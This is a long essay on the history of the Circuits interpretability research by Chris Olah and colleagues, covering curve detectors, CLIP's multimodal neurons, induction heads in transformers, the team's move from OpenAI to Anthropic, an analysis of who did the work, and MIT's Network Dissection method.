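The other three arguments come from the weights. One is that the connections into a curve detector form a recognizable method for detecting curves. Its main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors from earlier layers. The weights from a simpler curve detector form a 5 by 5 grid, and when the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights trace the curve. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for small curves at each point along a larger one. When the orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way inhibits the neuron.

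Another argument is that later neurons use the curve detectors as one would expect, to detect circles, spirals and the curvature of solid objects.

The grids for different orientations are roughly rotated copies of one another, a property the group called equivariance. This means there are far fewer grids to understand. For example, eight simple curve detectors and eight later ones, with orientations evenly spaced around the circle, have 8 × 8 = 64 grids, one for each pair. But if each grid depends only on the angle between its two detectors, apart from being rotated, only eight grids are different.

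Olah told 80,000 Hours that this kind of symmetry made the task about 50 times simpler in the real curve circuit. This appears to be the circuit of about 50,000 parameters that he called the largest anyone had carefully understood. Dividing by 50 leaves about 1,000 parameters, which a patient person can check.

For the remaining argument, the most demanding, the researchers built the curve detectors themselves, without copying the learned weights. Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to the method they had identified, and Cammarata expanded the result for publication. It covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up from simple detectors to full curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed the same artificial curves to the handmade neurons and the originals, and the responses approximately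 matched across a range of radii and orientations.

This is strong evidence that the method the researchers described can detect curves and is not just a plausible story about the weights. It is weaker evidence that they had found everything the original neurons do, because a match on artificial curves is little evidence of how the neurons respond to other things. The group acknowledged that something else might occasionally activate them.

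Goh had set a stricter standard in a comment under Hubinger's post. He said that a network people can understand should be able to replace the original without affecting final accuracy, though small differences in the weights would not matter.

With its extra curve features, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* also corrects the claim in *Zoom In* that the curve detectors together cover every orientation. There are gaps between the detectors' preferred angles.

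### Scale and selection

People could accept the curve circuit findings and still doubt that the research program would scale. A language model with 200 billion parameters is four million times as large as a circuit with 50,000. Even if symmetry made the whole model 50 times simpler, the gap would still be 80,000-fold. Filan raised the objection about scale in his review of Hubinger's post, after the first Circuits articles had come out. He wrote that the group's method involved inspecting neurons and weights by hand, and that he did not expect this to scale.

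Olah called this a very reasonable concern and the main drawback of circuits. He had several answers, none of them proven:

- Better models might be easier to understand, because weak ones lack the capacity to form clear concepts. He found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet, for example. He also cited work by Jacob Hilton, who found that features became easier to interpret as he trained models on more varied data.
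- Motifs such as equivariance might let researchers understand many circuits at once.
- Neurons might form larger structures, as cells form tissues. Researchers could then use a rough map of the whole network to choose which parts to examine closely, such as any involved in manipulating people.
- Society might simply pay more people to do it. If neural networks came to control important things, Olah said, employing 1,000 people to audit them would not be crazy.

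He was less keen on having AI do the inspecting, partly because he liked the idea of people understanding things for themselves. He also thought that approach would combine two immature kinds of research, either of which could fail.

The argument about better models is the most important of these, because if it is wrong, the task gets harder with every new generation. But Filan pointed out that a model can use humanlike concepts without making them easy to find, just as neuroscientists struggle to read such concepts from the wiring of a brain. Olah himself expected the trend to reverse at some point beyond human ability, as models developed concepts that were precise but alien to people. He also wrote that nobody in 2013 had expected this much progress on vision models, and that critics who now said language models or game-playing systems would be different might be moving the goalposts.

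Another concern was that the team might have picked examples that made attractive pictures, such as cars, curves and dog heads. An article about a few neurons can't show what the others are like, but Olah's 2020 slides give a fuller count. Of about 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, the team believed it understood about 3,000 quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. That is far more than a few selected examples, but it leaves about 7,000 neurons, mostly in the later layers, where the network identifies objects. The count also relies on the team's judgment of its own understanding. Olah wrote in the slides that no human yet understood any non-trivial neural network, and he proposed InceptionV1 as the obvious one to finish.

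The team made it easy for others to check its choices. OpenAI Microscope, a free website, let anyone look up any neuron in a set of standard vision models and see what activated it. A sceptic could skip the published examples and pick neurons at random. Olah liked that one organization could do the work once for everyone.

The Circuits thread had a similar purpose. *Thread* (Cammarata, Carter et al., 2020) introduced it as a collection of short articles with invited commentary, including criticism. The researchers also discussed unfinished work in a public channel on the Distill Slack. The channel had more than 300 members when Olah gave his talk, and the Slack as a whole had more than 600 by January 2021. This was close to the open science Olah had wanted to practise when he left Google, although most members only watched and he counted about 20 active participants.

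### CLIP and the value of being inside

Until this point, nearly everything the team published about circuits concerned models that anyone could download. OpenAI supplied salaries, computing systems for running many experiments at once, and hosting for Microscope. It also let the team spend years studying an already old classifier that OpenAI had not made. This support was valuable, but another funder with enough money and patience could have provided it.

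Unlike the models in the team's other studies, CLIP was one of OpenAI's own newest. During training, CLIP has to match each image in a set with its caption. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, published in Distill in March 2021, described what the team found inside CLIP.

The early layers contained many of the same features as other vision models, which gave universality some further support. The last layers were unlike anything the team had seen. One neuron responded to the colour yellow, to the written word "yellow", and to the words "lemon" and "banana". Another responded to photographs of Spider-Man, to drawings of him and to his name. Neuroscientists had found cells like this in people, including one that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he was tempted to say these neurons represented concepts, but was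 nervous about using such a loaded word.

The results also supported one of Olah's arguments for studying networks without deciding in advance what to look for. About 5% of CLIP's last layer concerned geography, which he said he would never have guessed. One neuron responded to things found across the northern part of the world, such as coniferous forests, deer and bears. Olah thought CLIP had learned these neurons because people write different captions in different places. The caption of a photograph from Canada, for example, is more likely to mention maple syrup.

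The team also found neurons for nearly every characteristic that American law protects from discrimination, including religion, pregnancy and disability. Researchers usually tested models for bias by race or gender, but Olah said they should also consider whether a model like CLIP might discriminate against parents or people with mental illness. Researchers can use these neurons to decide what to test, though a neuron for a characteristic doesn't prove that the model treats people unfairly. Olah did not favour simply removing such neurons, since a model may need to recognize offensive material to respond to it properly.

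The team found that CLIP's neurons respond to written words as well as to objects, and predicted that a written label could fool the model. When they stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. Olah thought some people had overestimated this as a safety problem, and that it might be easy to fix. He valued the test mainly as a check on the research, because researchers who can predict a model's behaviour from its neurons are less likely to be fooling themselves.

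Olah considered this study impossible without inside access to the newest models, and it is the clearest case before 2021 in which the research depended on a particular employer. But the main advantage of working at OpenAI was an earlier start. OpenAI publicly released smaller versions of CLIP in January 2021, two months before the article appeared, and outsiders could have begun looking for such neurons then. The team also had colleagues who knew how the model worked.

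While again making the case for Anthropic, Olah guessed that even safety researchers at a company training large models might work six months to a year behind if they were not closely involved in the training. Such a delay had not mattered for InceptionV1, which was years old and available to everyone.

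## What happened when the team's leader left to help found Anthropic?

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had helped to build its large language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. OpenAI, meanwhile, was shifting towards products. It had started selling access to GPT-3 soon after introducing it in May, and it now put one executive, Mira Murati, in charge of research, products and partnerships.

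OpenAI didn't name the colleagues, so readers of an online forum compiled a list in a thread called *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Chris Olah and Jack Clark had announced on Twitter that they were leaving. Commenters added Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann because another forum user named them. From LinkedIn profiles they added Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, who apparently left between December and February. The list is second-hand, but a paper published a year later supports most of it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives Anthropic as the affiliation of all 25 authors, who include everyone on the list except Daniela Amodei, whom they thank in the acknowledgements.

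Safety research continued at OpenAI after the departures. Paul Christiano, who had a safety team there, also left at about this time, but Jan Leike had recently arrived to lead work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

OpenAI's announcement mentions neither Olah nor interpretability, and Olah later argued in public for Anthropic, not against OpenAI. The list suggests one practical reason to leave, which was to study large language models alongside the people who trained them. Amodei had directed the work on these models, and Olah describes Brown as the lead author of GPT-3.

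### What remained of the Clarity team

Olah seems to have been the only member of the Clarity team who left for Anthropic at the start. Ludwig Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov are not on the forum's list. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", published in December 2021, lists none of the four among its 25 authors, though it thanks Goh and Cammarata.

The former colleagues continued to publish together for a little over three months. Five of the nine articles in the Circuits thread came out after the split. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) appeared on 27 January and *Curve Circuits* within the next eight days. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) followed on 4 February, and two more articles in April. Olah is an author of all five, according to ML Anthology's listing of that year's Distill articles. Much of the research must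 have been done at OpenAI, wherever each author worked by the time of publication. For example, *Zoom In* had already described high-low frequency detectors in March 2020.

The April articles partly answered the complaint that circuits were too small to matter by describing patterns across whole layers. *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) is about networks whose layers divide into parallel branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. In these networks, neurons of one kind tend to gather in the same branch. In the InceptionV1 layer mixed3b, all 30 neurons for curves and related shapes are in a branch that contains 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If neurons were placed in branches at random, the chance of this would be about (96/480)³⁰, or less than one in 10²⁰.

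That branch also has the largest grids of weights, which might suit curves better. But the matching branch one layer earlier has grids of the same size and specializes in colour, so grid size can't be the whole explanation.

*Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) began with horizontal stripes that Schubert took for a bug. The stripes appear in the weights of the last convolutional layer of many image classifiers. When Petrov trained a simple network on images turned by 90 degrees, the stripes turned too. They disappeared when he removed the step that averages each feature over the whole image before the final answer. The stripes therefore seem to preserve some information about vertical position that averaging would otherwise destroy. Removing the same step also eliminated them in InceptionV1 and a residual network, but not in VGG19.

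The credits show Olah handing over the work. Chelsea Voss wrote *Branch Specialization* from his initial draft and with his help. Petrov wrote the first version of *Weight Banding*, Voss improved it, and Olah helped edit it. *Weight Banding* came out on 8 April 2021 and was the last article in the thread.

It is mostly unclear what happened to the team after that, including whether OpenAI kept a group called Clarity through 2021 and 2022 and, if so, who led it. Nanda calls Cammarata an OpenAI interpretability researcher in The Inside View's 2023 podcast interview, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, so at least one member apparently stayed in the field and at the company. Shan Carter, who had worked on the thread's software, was writing with Anthropic's interpretability team by the time of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). OpenAI published on circuits again in *Weight-sparse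 transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), but none of the Clarity team is an author.

### Seventeen people and a supercomputer

Olah told 80,000 Hours that by mid-2021 Anthropic had 17 people in San Francisco and no office. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter includes a mission it can put ahead of profits for shareholders. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suspected that ordinary companies could do much the same. Olah agreed that the duty to shareholders was hard to enforce in practice, but said the legal form made sure Anthropic could put its mission first. Individual investors led by Jaan Tallinn had provided its first funding.

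The company spent tens of millions of dollars a year on its computing cluster, more than a million dollars per employee. Olah compared the business to biotechnology, where laboratories spend heavily on chemicals before they have anything to sell. Researchers were maintaining the cluster themselves, and it was sometimes unusable. Two of the three jobs Olah most wanted to fill were for engineers to maintain it and make models run efficiently on it, and the third was for a security expert. He estimated that a good engineer could improve the cluster's reliability by more than 10%, which was worth millions of dollars a year.

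Anthropic had no product, but Olah hoped that customers would care more about trustworthiness as models became capable, and that a company good at making models reliable could eventually earn money from doing so. He described Anthropic's "big bet on interpretability" as unusual. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the founders made interpretability central to the company's direction and decided to focus on language models.

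Olah had to assemble a new team at Anthropic. He, Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda developed the ideas in the December 2021 paper. Nanda had graduated in mathematics from Cambridge in 2020 and then done three internships in AI safety, none of which suited him well. He told The Inside View that he had underrated the chance to have Olah as a mentor. Elhage wrote Garcon, a library for examining the internals of models of any size, with help from Brown, McCandlish and Olah. Most of Anthropic's technical staff contributed to the systems that trained the models.

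### The case for working beside large models

Olah mainly argued that large models were coming whatever Anthropic did, and that they had problems small models lacked. Some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions even though other tests showed they had the right ones. Nobody could study this in a small model that could barely produce a coherent sentence. Safety researchers could therefore either wait for other people's models and stay years behind, or join an organization that trained its own.

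He had two further arguments. If deep learning turned out to be too dangerous to continue, governments and companies would need strong evidence before they agreed to stop, and he thought only people working with large models could produce that evidence. He also felt an obligation not to give up the progress AI might make on global poverty, neglected diseases and factory farming. That is a reason to want AI to succeed, but it has little to do with where safety researchers should work.

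Olah had "a lot of sympathy" for the worry that another company training large models makes everyone else hurry. He didn't think progress itself was harmful, but he feared races in which companies cut corners. He admitted that each time people saw someone use more computing power, the trend toward using more grew a little stronger. He thought a company's conduct mattered more than how much training it did. For example, a flashy demonstration might draw in more investment than a dry technical report, and building the largest model was different from building one slightly smaller than the largest.

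His main argument was that safety research becomes much more effective with large models. Using figures he made up on the spot, he compared a lab that puts 5% of its effort into safety with Anthropic putting in 50%. If access to large models also made the research 20 times as effective, Anthropic would get 10 × 20 = 200 times as much safety research from the same total effort. Nobody has measured that factor of 20, and a rival lab that trained large models would benefit from it too, which would reduce Anthropic's advantage to a factor of 10.

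Later events strengthen this objection. By 2025 Anthropic was selling its own models, and Amodei was writing that AI as a whole was ahead of interpretability, which might not have enough time to catch up. Nobody can say how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. But Anthropic had expected to do more research and less product development, and it now had products and competitors, which gave it reasons to hurry.

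Working beside large models also changed how openly Olah could share his research. He had left Google hoping to publish research as he did it. In a later forum comment, he wrote that Anthropic considered no area of research automatically safe to publish. The company weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviewed difficult cases.

### Following a path through a language model

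The group began studying transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3 and most other language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with attention heads followed by a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Elhage and colleagues began with much simpler models, which had at most two layers of attention heads and no MLPs.

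At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. The list begins as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result:

new list = old list + output of the layer

At the end, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token. The encoding is a table of weights, W_E, and the final conversion is another, W_U. A model with no layers in between simply applies one after the other:

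T = W_U W_E

Here T stands for the whole transformer. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

An attention head carries information from earlier positions to the current one. Programmers usually describe its calculation with three lists for each token, called the query, the key and the value. Elhage and colleagues rearranged the same calculation into two independent parts. The query–key (QK) circuit determines where the head looks. It gives each earlier position a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The output–value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from a position once it looks there. If A is the table of shares and xⱼ is the list at position j, the head adds this to the list at position i:

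output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV xⱼ

A one-layer model is therefore a product of three steps, in which it encodes the tokens, adds the heads' outputs and converts the result into scores. Multiplying out the brackets turns the product into a sum, with a term for each route from an input token to a prediction:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E)

The symbol ⊗ keeps apart what happens between positions, on its left, and what happens to the list at each position, on its right. Id means that nothing moves between positions, so the opening term is the same "Barack"-to-"Obama" table as before. Each remaining term belongs to one head, h. The head's shares also depend directly on the tokens, written t:

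Aʰ = softmax(tᵀ · W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_E · t)

Softmax turns scores into shares. Two tables, each with tokens along both sides, now describe everything about an attention head. W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_E shows how strongly one token makes the head attend to another, and W_U W_OVʰ W_E shows how attending to a token changes the score of each possible next token.

In a one-layer attention-only model, every path begins and ends at a token that anyone can read, so researchers can skip the slow step of working out what the neurons at both ends of a weight detect.

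The tables also explain some mistakes. Suppose a head looks back at "keep" from both "in" and "at", raising the score of "mind" in the first case (as in "keep it in mind") and "bay" in the second (as in "keep it at bay"). The current word helps determine whether the head looks at "keep", but "keep" alone determines which words' scores it raises, so the head also makes "keep it in bay" and "keep it at mind" more likely. The researchers often saw such errors.

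The team was careful not to overstate how much it understood. It compared its knowledge of a one-layer model to understanding a large database, where someone can know exactly how the database works but can't hold all its contents in their head. With about 50,000 tokens, one of these tables has 2.5 billion entries. Most of what a one-layer model does is simple copying. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the score of whatever token they looked at.

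### Why copying a sequence takes two layers

If a text has mentioned "Neel Nanda" five times, "Nanda" is a good guess after the next "Neel". To make that guess, a model has to find which token followed an earlier "Neel". A head in a one-layer model can't do this, because it scores each earlier token on its own. When it scores "Nanda", it has no information that "Neel" came just before. Adding more heads to the same layer doesn't help, since they all run at once and can't use one another's results.

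In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer can copy each token's identity one position forward. A head in the second layer can then find a position whose previous token matches the current one and copy the token there. Olah discovered these second-layer heads, and the group called them induction heads.

A made-up example uses four unrelated tokens, "river fork moon river". The model is at the last token and has to predict the next one. Suppose the second-layer head gives a score of 4 to any position whose previous token is "river" and 0 to all others.

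| Position | Token | Previous token, added by the first layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river | none | 0 |
| 2 | fork | river | 4 |
| 3 | moon | fork | 0 |
| 4 | river | moon | 0 |

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Position 2 gets e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and the others get 1 each, so its share is 54.6 / 57.6, or about 95%. The head attends almost entirely to position 2 and copies the token there, which raises the score of "fork". If "fork" does come next, the head attends to a position that followed "fork", which holds "moon", and the sequence repeats.

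In this mechanism, the first-layer head changes the key that the second-layer head uses to find a match. Nanda named this K-composition. First-layer heads can also change the query (Q-composition) or the value (V-composition), but neither seemed to matter much in the small model the group examined.

The group's hardest test used a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times, so nothing the model had learned about English could help it predict them. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token, as the theory predicted.

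The weights supported the theory too. An induction head needs one table that matches a token with itself and another that raises the score of the token it copies. Such tables should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own scores. A random table would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In every induction head, the eigenvalues of both tables were strongly positive overall. The researchers cautioned that this is good evidence of copying but not proof, because some tables with positive eigenvalues lower the scores of certain tokens they are supposed to copy.

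The researchers later found a bug in their software that affected one diagram. The corrected version showed more interaction between attention heads than they had thought, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attended to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism was still correct, but the model was more complicated than they had originally described.

### What carried over from vision

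The group kept the aim and publication style of the Circuits thread. The paper appeared on a new site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, but like Distill articles it had interactive diagrams and space for comments by other researchers. *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post that announced the work, says the paper came with a set of YouTube videos that went into more detail.

Some of the mathematics also carried over. An attention head that always attends to the previous token plays the same role in processing text as one position in a convolutional network's grid of weights plays in processing images. Other heads are more flexible and might attend to the previous verb, wherever it is.

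The researchers could no longer start with individual neurons. Layers only add to the residual stream, so rotating all its numbers together and adjusting the weights to match gives a model that behaves identically, and so no single number in the stream has to mean anything. The group multiplied the weights one part of the model uses to write to the stream by the weights another part uses to read from it, rather than interpreting the stream directly. This gave "virtual weights" between parts that might be many layers apart.

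The MLP blocks do contain ordinary neurons, which the group expected to study with the old method of finding out what each neuron represents. Some neurons near the start of a model responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings, but most others were much harder to interpret than neurons in image classifiers. Amodei describes the vast majority as an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, and says the problem blocked progress for a while. MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could explain less than a third of a normal model. They called this a major weakness.

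The induction heads also count somewhat against Olah's argument about large models. The group found them in a two-layer model that Elhage had built for the purpose, and training a model that small doesn't take a cluster costing tens of millions of dollars a year. Nanda, who had moved to Google DeepMind by then, told The Inside View in an interview that private models and computing power matter much less for mechanistic interpretability than for some other safety research. Amodei likewise wrote in 2025 that academics could do many parts of the work without huge computing resources.

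Large models helped the group check whether the small ones were misleading. The group said that experiments on large models had informed its ideas, and in a follow-up paper it found induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Nanda later found them in Chinchilla, DeepMind's unreleased 70-billion-parameter model.

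## How many people did the work, and how much hung on one of them?

Olah reached Anthropic without the rest of the Clarity team, and within a year he was publishing circuits research again with new colleagues. This does not by itself show that the program depended on him alone or that the others were replaceable. Author lists are a rough way to test this, but the contribution statements in the Distill articles are better because they separate having an idea from doing the experiments.

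The count below covers 14 works: the three main articles from before the Circuits thread, the thread's nine articles, the study of CLIP, and the first paper on transformers. The thread includes a survey of the neurons in InceptionV1's early layers, which grew out of Olah's attempt to spend at least a little time on every neuron in the network. Another article in the thread, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), collects neurons that are rotated, resized, recoloured or mirrored copies of one another.

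ML Anthology lists the authors of the first 13 works in order. "New names" are people who do not appear on any earlier row.

| Work | Year | Employer | Authors | New names | First author | Olah's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | 2017 | Google | 3 | 3 | Olah | First |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | 2018 | Google | 7 | 4 | Olah | First |
| *Activation Atlas* | 2019 | Google and OpenAI | 5 | 1 | Carter | Last |
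| *Zoom In* | 2020 | OpenAI | 6 | 3 | Olah | First |
| Survey of early layers | 2020 | OpenAI | 6 | 0 | Olah | First |
| *Curve Detectors* | 2020 | OpenAI | 6 | 0 | Cammarata | Last |
| *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* | 2020 | OpenAI | 5 | 1 | Olah | First |
| *High-Low Frequency Detectors* | 2021 | OpenAI | 5 | 0 | Schubert | Last |
| *Curve Circuits* | 2021 | OpenAI | 6 | 0 | Cammarata | Last |
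| *Visualizing Weights* | 2021 | OpenAI | 8 | 2 | Voss | Last |
| *Multimodal Neurons* | 2021 | OpenAI | 8 | 1 | Goh | Last |
| *Branch Specialization* | 2021 | OpenAI | 6 | 0 | Voss | Last |
| *Weight Banding* | 2021 | OpenAI | 6 | 0 | Petrov | Last |
| *A Mathematical Framework* | 2021 | Anthropic | 25 | 24 | Elhage | Last |

The employer column is approximate. Six of the 2021 works count as OpenAI's, although Olah had left by the time they came out. It is also unclear whether every author was an employee. Google described Arvind Satyanarayan, who worked on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, as a visiting researcher, and Schubert gave no employer on the equivariance article in December 2020.

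### A core group of seven

The new names add up to 39 people, but 24 of them come from the Anthropic paper, whose long author list includes many people who had helped to build the company's training systems. The other 13 works have only 15 authors between them:

3 + 4 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 15

If each name on each work counts as one credit, those 13 works have 77 credits. Olah and Schubert have 13 each, Cammarata and Goh have 10 each, and Petrov, Carter and Chelsea Voss have 7 each:

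13 + 13 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 67

67 / 77 ≈ 87%

Nobody else has more than two. So the core group, meaning the researchers who wrote several of the main papers, was these seven people.

Only 4 of the 39 people, or about 10%, stayed with the research when it moved between companies. Schubert, Carter and Ian Johnson appear on works from both Google and OpenAI. Olah is the only person with works from all three companies, and appears on all 14 works.

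Olah is the first author on five of the seven works published by the end of 2020 and on none of the seven from 2021. He is the last author on the other nine, a position that in many sciences goes to the head of the laboratory.

### Why the zero proves less than it seems to

Schubert also appears on all of the first 13 works, so by this measure he was as indispensable as Olah until April 2021. Because the research continued at Anthropic without him, being on every paper is poor evidence that a program would stop if someone left.

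The choice of works also favours Olah. Nine of the 14 belong to a series that he and his colleagues ran, in a journal that he had helped to found, though other people edited at least two of the articles. Ian Goodfellow handled the reviews of *Feature Visualization*, and Justin Gilmer was acting editor for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. ML Anthology's list of Olah's publications includes two more Distill articles, one led by Mordvintsev in 2018 and one by Jacob Hilton in 2020. Adding them would raise the totals to 16 works and 41 people and lower Olah's share of first authorships from 5 of 14 (36%) to 5 of 16 (31%). He would still be on all 16, but any work taken from a list of his own publications would include him.

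Author lists also leave out people without whom the program might not have existed. Jeff Dean, who gave Olah his start at Google Brain, is on none of them, and neither are the engineers who designed InceptionV1. *Zoom In* thanks more than 60 people by name, including neuroscientists who had criticized the researchers' methods and members of the public Slack channel who had commented on the work.

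### Who had the ideas and who did the experiments

The way the group ordered authors' names partly explains why Olah appears to have led fewer papers in 2021. Voss is first author of *Visualizing Weights*, but Olah wrote the article and designed the original figures. Voss converted it to Distill's format, improved the diagrams and edited some of the text.

Seven of the thread's nine articles began with Olah's work. He made the first attempts to explain neurons by their weights, which led to *Zoom In*, and he started the survey of early layers. He noticed that the curve detectors formed a family and worked out roughly how the network builds them, which led to two articles. He identified high-low frequency detectors as worth studying, wrote the explanatory document that became *Visualizing Weights*, and was the first to notice that similar neurons cluster in the same branch.

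No single person discovered what the equivariance article describes, because examples kept turning up in different people's investigations. Only *Weight Banding*, which grew out of Schubert's supposed bug, clearly began with someone else.

Having the idea was often a small part of the work. Many of the figures in *Curve Detectors* started as rough versions that Olah made in mid-2018, but the article did not appear until 2020. The group had guessed that understanding the curve family would take a week, but spent months on it. During that time Cammarata designed a new test of how the neurons respond to curves of different radii. He also proposed a way to check which parts of a photograph made a neuron fire, and connected the work to older research on detecting curves by computer. Goh wrote the code for an experiment that used the neurons to trace curves in photographs.

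For the follow-up, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata went through the earlier layers family by family to find out what fed into the curve detectors. Olah's early sketch of the mechanism turned out to be broadly right, but a sceptic would have had little reason to believe it in 2018. The group's best evidence for its claim about features was the case that these neurons really detect curves, and that case depends heavily on Cammarata's work.

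The same division of labor appears in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. Olah suggested the subject, and Schubert and Voss wrote the code for the experiments and then the article. Schubert measured how the neurons respond to artificial patterns and looked for similar neurons in other networks. Voss tested whether the parts of the network that feed into these neurons respond to fine and coarse texture in general, or only to particular patterns. Olah helped with some of the code and commented on the text.

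Some of Olah's discoveries depended on other people's tools. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues write that the group found the pattern only because Schubert's early version of Microscope made it easy to browse the neurons in a layer. They also thank Brice Ménard, who was not a co-author, for pushing them to look for larger structures.

At Google, Olah had more often developed ideas that came from Mordvintsev. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* began with demonstrations Mordvintsev made in 2015. Olah generalized them in early 2017 and added the estimates of how much each neuron contributes to an answer. Satyanarayan then made most of the final interactive figures. Mordvintsev also introduced the method that *Feature Visualization* used to make several different pictures for one neuron. Olah seems to have been particularly good in those years at seeing how a striking demonstration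 could be used and turning it into a method for other people.

The researchers wrote these credits themselves, in articles that Olah co-wrote and often drafted. Olah led the team, and he and his colleagues may have been generous in crediting each other. In several of the statements, they also warn that contributions are hard to separate, since the group often did the research before deciding how to divide it into articles. But the pattern is consistent across articles with five different first authors, and the statements credit specific people with specific tasks, so politeness is unlikely to explain most of it.

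### Did one man carry the program?

The move to Anthropic is the best evidence that the program depended heavily on Olah. None of the other six members of the core group co-wrote the 2021 transformer paper. The program kept its aim and style even though nearly all the people were new. Anthropic's index page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists the Distill articles of 2020 and 2021 as its own earlier work, but of the nine people who wrote those articles, only Olah also co-wrote the transformer paper.

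He had also done the most to spread the program's ideas. Before *Zoom In* came out, he presented its argument in a keynote at a 2019 workshop, and the group gave informal versions of the talk at MILA and the Vector Institute, two Canadian AI institutes, and at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. He also mentored the people on the Clarity team. If he had lost interest in 2018, probably no one else at OpenAI would have started a team to read weights by hand.

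However, the acknowledgements of the earlier articles name several of Olah's future co-authors at Anthropic. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* thanks Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson for conversations about safety, and Jack Clark for help with publicity. *Zoom In* thanks Amodei and Brown again, along with Sam McCandlish and Amanda Askell. So at least 6 of the 24 new authors on the transformer paper had already talked with Olah's group about its research or helped with it, some of them more than three years earlier. Some of the six also helped to found the company that then paid for the work, so Olah's friendships may have mattered as much to the program's survival as his ideas did.

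The transformer paper was also a group effort. Elhage led it, and he, Olsson and Nanda all helped develop its ideas. Goh led the CLIP study, probably the most striking result from the OpenAI years, and Carter led *Activation Atlas* at Google.

A fair test would also need a period in which the others continued without Olah, and there is hardly any evidence of that kind. The closest case is OpenAI after he left, where his former colleagues knew the methods as well as anyone but added no article to the thread without him. The work could have lost its direction, but it could equally be that his colleagues preferred other projects or that OpenAI wanted them to do something else.

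Outsiders did not fill the gap, at least in the thread, which was open to them. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that Stefan Sietzen, a member of the Slack channel, had taken many of their ideas further, and that they looked forward to his work in later articles. None of the thread's nine articles lists him as an author. Ben Egan, who commented on drafts in the channel, did become a co-author of *Visualizing Weights*, but he is credited with helping Swee Kiat Lim write a second version of its code.

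Olah was probably the hardest person to replace, because he supplied most of the starting points and was the only author who did this work at all three companies. Without Cammarata, Goh, Schubert and the others, though, the program would have had many promising ideas but much less evidence for them. Anthropic could find new people to run experiments once it had money and a leader who knew what to look for. Nobody had to find a new leader between 2017 and 2021, so we don't know whether anyone could have.

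## Could a university have been its home?

Researchers outside Olah's group were also trying to find out what single neurons detect. In April 2017, seven months before *Feature Visualization*, five researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a way to label neurons automatically. They applied it to several image classifiers, including GoogLeNet, a design Olah's group usually called InceptionV1. Their work is the best evidence of what a university could do with the same problem in the same years.

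### Scoring neurons against a list of concepts

The method requires images already labelled with what they show and where. The MIT group merged five image collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels.

To score a neuron, a program runs every Broden picture through the network and finds the activation that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges each map of the neuron's activations to the size of the picture and marks the pixels above that level. It then compares the marked pixels with those that carry a given label, such as "lamp", across the whole collection:

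IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, 2,000 pixels are labeled "lamp", and 300 are in both groups. Together the groups cover 1,000 + 2,000 − 300 = 2,700 pixels, so the IoU is 300 / 2,700, or about 0.11.

The researchers called a neuron a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and gave it the label that produced that score. This is a low bar, since two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their pixels. Changing the threshold affects how many detectors each network has, but the researchers found that it does not affect which networks have more.

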